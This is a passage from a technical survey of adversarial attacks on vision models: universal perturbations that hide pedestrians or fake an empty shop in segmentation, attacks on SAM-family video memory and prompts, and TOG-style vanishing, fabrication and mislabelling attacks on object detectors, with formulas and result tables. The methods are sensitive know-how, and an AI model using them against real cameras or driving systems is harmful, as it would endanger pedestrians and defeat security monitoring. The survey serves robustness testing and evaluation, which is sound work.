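The attacker usually has no true labels for a new image, so they build the false map from the model's own prediction. With a fixed surveillance camera in a shop, the attacker can save the prediction from a moment when the shop is empty and use it as the target for all later frames, so the model's output would still show an empty shop during a burglary.

A saved map doesn't suit a moving camera, so the attacker instead takes the current prediction, deletes one class and gives each deleted pixel the label of the nearest remaining pixel. For example, if one row of the prediction is road, road, person, person, person, person, pavement, the two left-hand person pixels become road and the two right-hand ones become pavement.

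The new map agrees with the old one almost everywhere, which causes a problem for the loss. In the street scene with 9,900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, an unweighted sum gives the road 99 times the pedestrian's total weight, and the easiest way to keep the loss low is to leave the image alone. Metzen and colleagues therefore weight the two groups:

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\left[\omega \sum_{j \in \text{hidden class}} L_j + (1-\omega)\sum_{j \in \text{rest}} L_j\right]$$

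With ω = 0.9999, the pedestrian has about 101 times the road's total weight. Much like DAG, the attack also leaves out of the loss any pixel that already has its target label with a confidence above 0.75.

The table gives their results for different weights on unseen images, with a budget of 10/255.

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels that match the target |
|---|---|---|
| no weighting | 41% | 96% |
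| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

### One perturbation for every street scene

To build a universal perturbation Ξ, Metzen and colleagues average the gradient over m training images and take a signed step, as in PGD:

$$\Xi \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\left\{\Xi - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x_k+\Xi,\; y_k^{\text{target}})\right)\right\}$$

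They ran 60 steps of one grey level each. The model was FCN-8s, a version of FCN with a VGG-16 backbone. It scored 64.8% mIoU on Cityscapes. They shrank the images to 1,024 × 512 pixels, built the perturbations on training images and tested them on the 500-image validation set.

For the fixed scene, they used all 2,975 training images and chose the label map of an arbitrary street in Mönchengladbach as the target. To hide pedestrians, they used 1,700 training images that contained them. A full-size perturbation overfitted these images, so they optimised a 512 × 512 tile and repeated it across the image. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels on new images but disturbed the rest of the scene more.

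| Result on validation images | ε = 2/255 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scene: pixels that match the target | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 34% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| Other pixels that match the target | 94% | 85% | 86% | 87% |

Some of the match in the first row would probably exist without the attack. Most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so two unrelated maps agree at many pixels. This overlap matters most at 2/255 and can't explain a 91% match.

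At 10/255, the pedestrian attack also gives the wrong label to about 14% of the other pixels, or roughly 70,000 per image, and Metzen and colleagues concede that a person looking closely would probably become suspicious. Perturbations built for one image at a time hid the pedestrians and preserved the other labels almost perfectly, so the extra errors come from using one pattern for every image.

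The perturbations also worked on CamVid, another set of driving images, where 78% of pixels took the fixed scene's labels. On a different network, PSPNet, the fixed-scene perturbation cut mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8% but largely failed to produce the chosen scene, as the IoU between the prediction and the attacker's map was only 9.5%. This fits an observation in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, that perturbations learned on different segmentation networks look different. An attacker may not even need training images. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes GD-UAP, which builds universal perturbations without data and also works on segmentation.

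### Houdini: putting the task metric into the loss

Cross-entropy is only a stand-in for the score that testers report. The mIoU depends on counts of pixels, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves it exactly as it was, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a loss that contains the metric and still has a usable gradient:

$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\right]\cdot \ell(\hat y,y)$$

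Here $g(x,y)$ is the model's score for the correct output $y$, $\hat y$ is the model's predicted output, γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and $\ell$ is the task loss, such as 1 minus the IoU. If the correct and predicted outputs have equal scores, the probability is 0.5. If the predicted output's score is higher by 2, the probability is 0.98. The product never exceeds the task loss and approaches it as this difference grows.

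With δ for the gap between the two scores, the gradient raises the predicted output's score and lowers the correct one's, each with strength

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\delta^2/2}\;\ell(\hat y,y)$$

Without the task loss $\ell$, this is 0.40 for a tie and 0.05 for a gap of 2, so the gradient shrinks once the wrong output leads by a wide margin. While the prediction is perfect, $\ell$ is zero and there is no gradient, so the attacker has to replace $\hat y$ with another output, such as the runner-up.

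The metric appears in this gradient only as a multiplier. If an attack computes one task loss for the whole label map and normalises the length of every step, the multiplier cancels out and only the score gap determines the step's direction. Cisse and colleagues normalised their steps in a similar attack on human pose estimation, but they don't explain how they score a whole label map for segmentation, so it is unclear how much of Houdini's advantage comes from the metric.

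Houdini had a limited advantage over the training loss. On the Dilation10 network, halving the mIoU on Cityscapes took a root-mean-square change of 0.0026 with Houdini and 0.0037 with the training loss. In targeted attacks, Houdini also needed less change to get halfway (0.0054 against 0.0074), but by the end of the run the two were level, at 0.0392 and 0.0389. Both are about four times the 0.0095 that Houdini used in a full untargeted run, so forcing a chosen map takes a much larger change than forcing an arbitrary wrong one. The chosen maps included the labels of other street scenes and, in one case, the outline of a cartoon minion.

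### Changing one region to relabel another

All these attacks are allowed to change the hidden object's own pixels. Nakka and Salzmann (2019) forbid this in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They use two non-overlapping masks, one for the pixels the attacker may change and one for the pixels whose labels should change. The loss pushes the predictions for the second group towards the nearest background label and holds all other predictions at their original values.

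They tested five networks on 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. The attacker could perturb only static parts of the scene, such as road and buildings, and had to keep a minimum distance from every moving object. The table gives the share of moving-object pixels that took the chosen background label, which could not exceed 90% because the attack stopped there.

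| Network | Clean mIoU | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN labels each pixel mostly from its surroundings, so a distant perturbation has little effect on the label. PSPNet pools features over large parts of the image, and PSANet and DANet use attention to connect distant positions. This wider context helps them recognise a car from the road around it, but it also lets a distant perturbation change how they label the car.

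Nakka and Salzmann's results suggest that a network's sensitivity to these attacks depends on how it uses context rather than on its accuracy, although they conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive. DANet is barely more accurate than FCN, but at 100 pixels the attack relabels 43% of the targeted pixels on DANet and none on FCN.

A single patch in the centre of every image had a similar effect, but not on every network. It covered 2.3% of the image and changed 60% of all labels on PSANet, 11% on PSPNet and 4% on FCN. The patch was clearly visible, changing pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 grey levels.

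Indirect attacks can also evade a common check that labels overlapping crops of an image separately and tests whether the labels agree where the crops overlap. The check scored between 0.89 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, on attacks that changed the whole label map. It scored between 0.50 and 0.61 when the attacker perturbed only static regions to relabel moving objects. A tester who wants to know whether a model can be made to miss a car should therefore let the attack perturb the background as well as the car.

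### Models that segment whatever the user points at

Unlike the networks above, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, takes a prompt from the user, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask of the object there without a class label. An attacker therefore has no label to falsify and usually tries to remove the mask instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made mask removal their basic goal in *Attack-SAM* and found that an attack could also produce any mask they wanted.

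Prompts make the attack harder because the user may click on the image after the attacker has perturbed it. A perturbation that hides a dog when the user clicks on its head may fail when they click on its back. But the prompt doesn't affect SAM's image encoder, so Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, ignore the masks and push the encoder's output as far as possible from its value on the clean image. Perturbations of at most 1/255 were often enough to change the masks drastically for point, box and text prompts. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) describes an attack that disrupts segmentation anywhere inside a region the attacker marks.

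Later work produced universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SAM Meets UAP* that the usual way of attacking single images failed to produce a universal perturbation for SAM. They used contrastive learning instead, which trains by comparing similar and dissimilar examples. *DarkSAM* (2024) changed both the image's spatial content and its frequencies. At 10/255, it lowered SAM's score by 98.25% on frames from two video datasets.

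### Video models and their memory

The same attack lowered the score of SAM 2, the video version, by only 22.26%. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), who made this comparison in *Vanish into Thin Air*, attribute the smaller drop to two features of SAM 2. It reuses the user's prompt from the first frame throughout the video, and it keeps a memory of earlier frames that can correct an error in the current one.

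Their attack, UAP-SAM2, divides each frame into 256 regions and draws a random prompt in each, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one prompt. Its loss function pushes the model to label object pixels as background, moves the encoder's features away from their clean values, and drives the features of neighbouring frames apart. With point prompts and a budget of 10/255, the attack reduced the smallest SAM 2 model's mIoU to 37.0% on YouTube-VOS, 42.5% on DAVIS and 33.7% on MOSE, where clean scores averaged above 76%. The model therefore still segmented many objects, although the paper's title suggests that they vanish.

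Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) offer an explanation in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*. SAM-type video models compute a soft map of values, then apply a threshold to get the mask. An attack can empty the mask while leaving a faint outline of the object in the soft map. Because the model stores features built from the soft map, it may find the object again a few frames later.

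Their attack, AUV, targets the memory directly. On the first frame, it pulls the stored features towards those that an empty mask would produce. On later frames, it flattens the features that the model computes from its memory, so that no location stands out. SAM 3, the model under attack, scored 92.2 on clean DAVIS video in J&F, which averages the overlap of the masks and the accuracy of their outlines. Training the attack on the first frame alone lowered the score to 26.2, training on later frames alone lowered it to 28.9, and training on both lowered it to 8.4. UAP-SAM2, retrained on SAM 3 with the same settings, lowered it to 55.4.

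Attacking the memory also works when the attacker doesn't know which type of prompt the user will give. Shen and colleagues compared the features that SAM 3 computes for the same object from a mask, a point and a box. The cosine similarity between prompt types ranged from 0.61 to 0.86 in the part of the model that draws the mask, but was at least 0.98 in the memory. A perturbation trained only with mask prompts therefore also worked with points (7.1) and boxes (7.6). It stayed effective when a simulated user supplied the correct mask on every other frame.

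### When the prompt is a word

SAM 3 also accepts a noun phrase naming the class, such as "yellow bus", and outputs a mask for each matching object. It scores each candidate mask by multiplying the probability that the candidate matches the phrase by the probability that the concept is present anywhere in the image. In its usual setting, it keeps candidates that score above 0.5. A candidate with a match probability of 0.9 scores 0.86 and is kept if the presence probability is 0.95, but scores 0.45 and is dropped if the presence probability is 0.5. Because all candidates share the same presence probability, an attacker who lowers it far enough removes every mask.

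Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, found that targeting the presence probability alone hardly works. Their attack, UCD, disturbs the image features and the shapes of the masks as well as the scores. At a budget of 8/255, the average precision of the masks fell from 59.4 to 57.3 when the score term targeted only the presence probability, to 37.5 when it targeted only the match probability, and to 18.7 when it targeted the product of the two. At 4/255, the full attack reduced it to 56.7.

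*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvPCS, which trains a perturbation on points, boxes and phrases together. For each type, it generates several candidate prompts and picks the one with the highest detection score, on the assumption that a perturbation that defeats the hardest prompt will defeat the others. At 10/255, it cut the average video mIoU of three SAM 3 models from 70.2% to 4.6% with text prompts. The attack was least effective against boxes. On YouTube-VOS, SAM 3 still scored 39.6% with box prompts but only 6.3% with points, probably because a box gives the model much more information about where the object is.

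The two SAM 3 papers report very different results for UAP-SAM2 on images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it lowered SAM 3's average precision only from 59.4 to 56.8, while in the AdvPCS tests it cut mIoU from 81.7% to 11.6%. The papers used different metrics, prompts and budgets. Wang and colleagues also optimized each attack less, with two updates on each of 100 images, compared with 15 passes over 1,500 frames in the AdvPCS tests.

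Wang and colleagues also seem to have tested one defence with too weak an attack. They fine-tuned SAM 3's output layers on perturbed images, and the old perturbation still lowered average precision to 20.8. A new perturbation, built for the fine-tuned model, lowered it only to 32.3. An attacker would use the old perturbation, so the higher figure is a poor measure of the defence.

### Sending the mask to the wrong object

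An attack can also make a tracker follow something other than the target. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) presents DistractAttack, which runs SAM 2.1 on the clean and perturbed video side by side and collects regions that the model might confuse with the target, including areas with similar features and alternative masks that the model generated but did not select. The loss then suppresses the mask on the target and strengthens it on the most promising of these regions.

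The most damaging version changed only the first frame. At 4/255, it cut the average J&F over four datasets from 87.2 to 19.6. One perturbation applied to every frame of a video at 8/255 left it at 51.0. The model forms its memory of the target in the first frame, so an error there persists through clean frames. But this attacker knows the user's initial prompt, and UAP-SAM2 and AUV do not require that knowledge.

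The first-frame attack mostly made the mask disappear, even though its loss was designed to misdirect the mask. In tracking tests, the tracker's rate of wrongly reporting no target rose from 0.4% to 65.7%, while its rate of drifting elsewhere rose from 0.7% to 9.3%.

| Attack | Model | Perturbation | Budget | Prompt | Score, clean to attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCD | SAM 3 | one for all images | 8/255 | text | mask AP, five datasets: 59.4 to 18.7 |
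| AdvPCS | SAM 3 | one for all videos | 10/255 | text | mIoU, SA-CO: 68.5 to 0.0 |
| AdvPCS | SAM 3 | one for all videos | 10/255 | box | mIoU, YouTube-VOS: 88.3 to 39.6 |
| AUV | SAM 3 | one for all videos | 10/255 | mask | J&F, DAVIS: 92.2 to 8.4 |
| AUV | SAM 2.1-B+ | one for all videos | 10/255 | mask | J&F, DAVIS: 89.0 to 12.1 |
| DistractAttack | SAM 2.1-L | one per video, all frames | 8/255 | mask | J&F, DAVIS: 91.9 to 59.4 |
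| DistractAttack | SAM 2.1-L | one per video, first frame | 4/255 | mask | J&F, DAVIS: 91.9 to 15.9 |

AUV, which uses one perturbation for all videos, did far more damage than the all-frames version of DistractAttack, which fits a perturbation to each video and so should do at least as much. The budgets and model sizes differ slightly, but the number of steps is a likelier cause. Gebremedhin and colleagues stopped after ten passes, and in their own tests 15 passes made the all-frames attack clearly stronger on tracking. Anyone who uses this attack to judge a model should run it until the score stops falling.

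## Making objects vanish, appear or change label in one-stage detectors

DAG and R-AP need region proposals, which one-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 don't have. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for targeted objectness gradient, therefore attacks the detector's training loss. The attacker chooses a list of objects for the detector to report, which can be empty, and the method changes the image until the detector's output fits that list.

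### Changing the desired output

YOLOv3 lays several grids over the image and computes a few candidate boxes in each cell. Candidate $i$ has a box, an objectness score $C_i$ between 0 and 1, and a probability for each class. Training assigns each true object to one candidate. With $m_i = 1$ for a candidate that has an object and $m_i = 0$ for all others, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_{\text{noobj}}\,L_{\text{noobj}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

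- $L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_i m_i \log C_i$ penalises low objectness where there is an object.
- $L_{\text{noobj}} = -\sum_i (1-m_i)\log(1-C_i)$ penalises high objectness where there is none.
- $L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_i m_i\left[(x_i-\hat x_i)^2+(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+(\sqrt{w_i}-\sqrt{\hat w_i})^2+(\sqrt{h_i}-\sqrt{\hat h_i})^2\right]$ penalises errors in the predicted centre, width and height, which carry hats.
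- $L_{\text{class}}$ is the binary cross-entropy between the true and predicted class probabilities, summed over the classes and over the candidates with $m_i = 1$.

The two λ factors weight their terms. TOG uses the PGD update with a minus sign, so each step lowers the loss for the attacker's list $O^*$.

For a vanishing attack, $O^*$ is empty, so every $m_i$ is 0 and $L_{\text{noobj}}$ is the only one of the four terms that remains. Reducing it lowers the objectness of every candidate in the image.

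For fabrication, $O^*$ is the detector's output on the clean image, and the attack raises the loss. Raising $L_{\text{noobj}}$ increases objectness in empty places, which creates phantom boxes. But the attack also raises the other three terms, so it hides real objects and spoils their boxes and labels.

To mislabel objects, the attack lowers the loss with respect to an $O^*$ that keeps the original boxes but gives them wrong labels. $L_{\text{obj}}$ and $L_{\text{loc}}$ keep the boxes in place, while $L_{\text{class}}$ changes the labels. Chow and colleagues try two wrong labels for each object, the class with the second-highest probability ("most likely") and the class with the lowest ("least likely").

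### When a box disappears

YOLOv3 scores a candidate box by multiplying its objectness by its highest class probability. A box labelled "dog" with an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.8 scores 0.72. If the threshold is 0.5, the box vanishes once its objectness falls below 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

With an objectness of 0.9 and a score threshold of 0.5, lowering the class probability below 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 also removes the box, unless another class scores above the threshold. If "dog" drops to 0.5 and "cat" rises to 0.6, the box scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and stays, now labelled "cat". Objectness multiplies every class probability, so a box with an objectness below 0.5 disappears whatever its class probabilities are.

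As with region proposals, the attack must also remove every other candidate box on the dog. Suppose a second box overlaps the first and has an objectness of 0.75 and a class probability of 0.8, for a score of 0.6. On the clean image, NMS deletes it because the first box scores higher. If an attack lowers only the first box's objectness to 0.6, that box scores 0.48 and is discarded. NMS then keeps the second box, and the detector still reports a dog.

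TOG's vanishing loss deals with such replacements because it covers all candidates at once. The derivative of $-\log(1-C)$ with respect to the raw objectness score, before the sigmoid, is $C$. The two dog boxes therefore get weights of 0.9 and 0.75, and a background candidate with an objectness of 0.01 gets almost none. As a box's objectness falls, so does its weight, and the stronger boxes account for more of the gradient. Cross-entropy in an untargeted segmentation attack, by contrast, gives the most weight to pixels that are already misclassified.

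### Why the objectness terms are enough

In a second paper, from July 2020, Chow and colleagues use only the objectness terms of the loss for vanishing and fabrication, arguing that objectness dominates the decision about whether an object exists. This does not change the vanishing attack on YOLOv3, because the empty list of target objects already removes the other terms. The two papers report almost the same mAP after that attack, 0.31 and 0.32.

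The change does affect the fabrication attack. The July version raises the objectness loss for an empty list, which pushes up the objectness of every candidate, including those on real objects. In the earlier version, $L_{\text{obj}}$ pushes down the objectness of the candidate assigned to a dog, while $L_{\text{noobj}}$ pushes up that of its neighbours. These boxes cover nearly the same pixels, so the two effects probably partly cancel. YOLOv3's mAP under fabrication was 1.41 in the first paper and 0.25 in the second. For SSD512, another one-stage detector, it was 8.34 and 0.50.

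*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) gives another reason to prefer the objectness loss. A perturbation built from the class loss or the location loss is unlikely to damage both classification and localization, while the objectness loss is related to both.

Not every detector has an objectness score, so when Li and Shafto (2024) ran TOG on five detectors in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, they had to choose the loss terms separately for each. For SSD and RetinaNet they used the class loss, because it includes a "background" class. For Faster R-CNN they combined the RPN's objectness loss with the second stage's class loss. "TOG-vanishing" can therefore mean different losses on different detectors, and a test report should list the terms used.

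### Results with ten steps

Chow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.031 (about 8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1 and took at most ten steps of 0.008. They attacked the entire VOC and COCO test sets. The table gives mAP from the first paper. YOLOv3-M is a version with a smaller backbone, and the numbers after "SSD" are the input size in pixels.

| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most likely label | Least likely label | Universal |
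|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3-M, VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

The attacks with a separate perturbation for each image produce similar mAP scores, but their effects differ more clearly in the July paper's counts of the boxes that remain at each score threshold. Vanishing sharply reduced the count at every threshold, fabrication greatly increased it, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged.

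mAP is especially misleading for mislabelling. The least likely label gave the lower mAP on all five detectors, but it was the harder label to force. In the July tests, fewer than 80% of objects took it, although almost all of them lost their true label. With the most likely label, a larger share of the mislabelled objects took the label the attacker had chosen. A tester who needs to know whether a stop sign can become one particular other sign should report the share of objects that take that label.

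The July paper's success rate for fabrication is also easy to misread, because it counts any image that has more boxes after the attack than before. An attack that hides five dogs and adds six false boxes would count as a success, but one that hides ten dogs and adds ten false boxes would not.

Resizing the perturbed images weakens TOG, though less than it weakens DAG and R-AP. An untargeted TOG attack built for YOLOv3 at 416 × 416 pixels reduced mAP to 0.56 at that size. When Chow and colleagues resized the images, mAP rose to 12.16 at 480 × 480 and 25.26 at 352 × 352.

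### One perturbation for every image

The last column of the table shows results for a universal perturbation that hides objects. Chow and colleagues built it from 12,800 training images in up to 50 passes. For each image, they computed the small change that helps its objects vanish, added it to the shared perturbation, and clipped the sum to the budget. This took eight hours for YOLOv3-M. Adding the perturbation to a new image took about 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for a vanishing attack built for that image.

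Sharing one pattern across images makes the attack weaker. YOLOv3 on VOC kept 17% of its clean mAP and SSD512 kept 58%. SSD512 was also the most resistant to per-image vanishing attacks, so the shared pattern may not be the only reason for its higher score.

Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because applying the pattern requires no access to the detector. But building the pattern requires the detector's gradients, and each result in the table comes from the same detector that the pattern was built on. Their only evidence that the pattern transfers to other detectors is one example image.

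An older method, U-DOS, also adds up changes that each hide every object in one image. Its original objective raised the probability of "background" and lowered the probabilities of the object classes. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) dropped the background term when applying U-DOS to driving, because some detectors have no background class.

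Universal perturbations can create objects too. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) changes the detector's internal features to make it report nonexistent objects of a chosen class. Its success rates were much higher than TOG's, which were close to zero on YOLOv5. The perturbations contain recognisable outlines of the chosen class, such as a cat or a person.

The class of the phantom objects affects how much they disrupt the system that uses the boxes. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) trained universal perturbations with a budget of 8 against YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 and fed the detections to a tracker. Tracking accuracy fell, though generally by less than under per-image attacks. Most of the phantoms were small "birds" on YOLOv3 and "chairs" on YOLOv4. A driving system mainly tracks vehicles and would often filter out such boxes, so phantom cars would be a better target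 for an attacker.

### Hiding one object by changing another

To remove a single object with TOG, the attacker deletes only that object from the desired list. Li and Shafto add the restriction that the attack may change only pixels inside the box of a different object that does not overlap the target. In their opening scenario, someone puts a patch on a bench and a self-driving car misses a nearby stop sign. Investigators find the patch but have trouble proving its purpose.

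They randomly chose pairs of correctly detected objects in COCO images and ran each attack on each detector for up to 200 steps on 4,000 images. In the main tests, the only limit on the change was that pixel values had to stay in their valid range, so the altered object could look badly corrupted. When the change was limited to 0.05, or about 13/255, the attacks succeeded slightly less often and the trends stayed the same.

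YOLOv3 and SSD were about equally easy to attack in this way. The odds of making the target vanish (successes divided by failures) were about a tenth as high on Faster R-CNN as on YOLOv3, and about a fifth as high on RetinaNet.

An attacker can also raise the success rate by choosing which object to target and which other object to alter. Li and Shafto picked targets with a confidence below 0.5. The object they altered covered more than a quarter of the image, and its distance from the target was less than a quarter of the image's width or height. Vanishing and mislabelling attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. On the other three detectors, an untargeted attack worked best, with more than 60% success.

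The attack can alter an arbitrary region instead of an object. It almost always made the target vanish on YOLOv3 and SSD when it could change a square more than half as long as the image and less than 5% of the image's length from the target. Altering a real object usually worked less well than altering an arbitrary region of the same size at the same distance. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) also removed detections by changing only pixels outside the bounding box, in one case with a blur too faint to see. This worked less often than changing the pixels inside, but the successful changes were smaller.

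Li and Shafto's results only weakly support their recommendation of two-stage detectors as a defence. The three resistant detectors were RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, and RetinaNet has only one stage. All three use a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid, while YOLOv3 and SSD use other backbones, so the backbone could explain the difference as well as the number of stages could. Any advantage seems to disappear when the attacker can change the whole image. In the July TOG tests, the vanishing attack left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 0.14, lower than YOLOv3's 0.32.

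### Moving the boxes

An attack can move the predicted box without changing its label. R-AP pulled the predicted box offsets towards a very large constant. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) instead pushes the offsets away from their true values, and argues that this should work better because the attack uses those known values.

NumbOD, by Zhou and colleagues, pulls the boxes that best fit each object towards a fixed place, along with the best-fitting boxes that also have the right label. It minimises

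$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} d(B_n, B^t_n) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n}\left[\log c_n^{\text{true}} - \log c_n^{\text{background}}\right]$$

together with a term that concentrates the change in the image's fine detail. Here $B_n$ is a predicted box, $B^t_n$ is the box that the attacker wants, $d$ is a distance between their corner coordinates, and the $c_n$ are class scores. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 100 and place both corners of $B^t_n$ at the image's corner (0, 0), so a box that got there would have no area.

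The formula allows any other target, such as the original box moved 50 pixels to the left, but they tested only the corner and attacked all objects in an image at once. Their results therefore don't show whether an attacker can shift one box by a chosen distance.

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack cut YOLOv5's mAP on COCO from 53.32 to 0.59. On VFNet, another one-stage detector, it lowered mAP to 5.49, while TOG lowered it to 12.85. But mAP also falls when labels change, so these figures don't measure how far the boxes moved.

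Zhou and colleagues give an example of this problem with LGP, the attack from *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023), which picks a few good candidates for each object and tracks them from step to step. LGP lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO to 1.49, yet in their example images the boxes are still on the main objects. A test of box-shifting should therefore report the IoU between each object's boxes before and after the attack.

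Some parts of an object affect the position of its predicted box more than others. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) changes pixels along an object's outline, which moved boxes further from their true positions than the other attacks tested. *Adversarial Attacks to Manipulate Target Localization of Object Detector* finds that different areas determine an object's position and its class, and perturbs only those that determine position.

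### What makes an object hard to remove

The obvious factor in whether an attack succeeds is the detector's confidence in the target, since a score of 0.95 must drop further than one of 0.55 for the box to vanish. In Li and Shafto's tests, lower confidence made success more likely for every detector and attack, but the size of the effect varied. Their regressions estimated that the odds of vanishing were about 1.5 times as high for a target with a confidence of 0.4 as for one at 0.9 on YOLOv3, and about 4.6 times as high on RetinaNet. The detector's average accuracy on the object's class had no consistent effect once they accounted for confidence.

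How quickly the score falls matters as well. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, combine the two factors to estimate, from the clean image alone, how much work it will take to make a person vanish. They define a person's margin as $g = \log s - \log\tau$, where $s$ is the score of the matching box before NMS and τ is the detector's threshold. With $b$ for the length of the margin's gradient and κ for its curvature along the steepest downward direction, the estimated distance to the threshold is

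$$D = \frac{2g}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa g}}$$

Without curvature, the distance is $g/b$, the margin divided by the slope. With a threshold of 0.5, a person detected with a score of 0.95 and a slope of 1 has a margin of 0.64 and a distance of 0.64. A person with a score of 0.55 and a slope of 0.1 has a margin of only 0.10 but a distance of 0.95, so the more confident detection is easier to remove. Positive curvature flattens the slope along the way. A curvature of 0.5 would raise the first person's distance from 0.64 to 0.80.

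Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector, using driving images from BDD100K and EventPed, a harder pedestrian dataset that includes night scenes and partly hidden people. They ran PGD and TOG for up to 500 steps and recorded how many steps each attack needed to first succeed. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimate and that number of steps, where 1 would mean the estimate put the images in exactly the right order.

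| Attack | BDD100K | EventPed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.975 | 0.922 |
| TOG | 0.607 | 0.701 |

The small step size probably helps explain the near-perfect result for PGD. It was 0.005, under an l2 limit of 2.0. If every step has that length, the number of steps largely measures the distance to the threshold, which the formula estimates. At that length, the two people in the example would take about 130 and 190 steps.

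Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker result for TOG to interactions between candidate boxes, including boxes that reappear after NMS. The formula includes only one box per person, not the others that could replace it, so someone with many strong overlapping boxes can be harder to remove than estimated. On BDD100K, the correlation for TOG also fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three, though EventPed showed no such decline.

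Part of the difficulty comes from the image itself. On BDD100K, 71% of the 20% of images that were hardest for PGD were also among the hardest 20% for TOG. The overlap was 80% on EventPed, and chance would give 20% on either dataset. On EventPed, the difficulty of images for the two attacks also matched more closely than either matched the formula's estimate, so the attacks share some source of difficulty that the formula misses.

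An attacker can use the estimate to spend more steps on hard images. Compared with giving every image the same number of steps, this raised the success rate on BDD100K by 3.1 percentage points for PGD and 1.5 for TOG. (The headline gain of 5.78 points comes from a comparison with randomly shuffled step counts.) The gains on EventPed were below one point.

These success rates count an attack on an image as successful if at least one person disappears, so the estimate for an image is the smallest distance among its people. If the attack has to hide everyone, the person who is hardest to hide determines the perturbation needed, and the largest distance would be the more natural guide. The l2 budget of 2.0 is also very small. Spread evenly over a 640 × 640 colour image with values from 0 to 1, it changes each value by about half a grey level, so a person who is still detected after this attack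 may vanish at 8/255.

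## Detectors without anchor boxes and transformer detectors

Because CenterNet and DETR have neither region proposals nor objectness scores, attacks on CenterNet have to target its heatmap, and attacks on DETR have to target its prediction slots or the attention layers that supply them with information.

### Attacking CenterNet's heatmap

CenterNet detects an object wherever the heatmap for a class has a peak above a threshold. Each heatmap position covers 4 × 4 pixels of the image. CenterNet has no proposal stage, so DAG has no proposals to relabel. Liao, Wang and colleagues presented the first attack on an anchor-free detector in *Category-wise Attack* (2020) and revised it in *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021).

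They first tried attacking only the detected peaks. Every peak changed class, but mAP barely fell because new peaks replaced the old ones. Suppose the scores across the middle of a dog are 0.10, 0.28, 0.80, 0.25 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.30. If an attack lowers the peak to 0.10, the position to its left becomes the new peak. If that position's score then rises by just 0.02, the detector reports the dog again, in a box shifted by 4 pixels. If the box is 100 pixels wide, the old and new boxes have an IoU of 0.92. New peaks can also appear further away, for example at the centres of a person's upper and lower halves.

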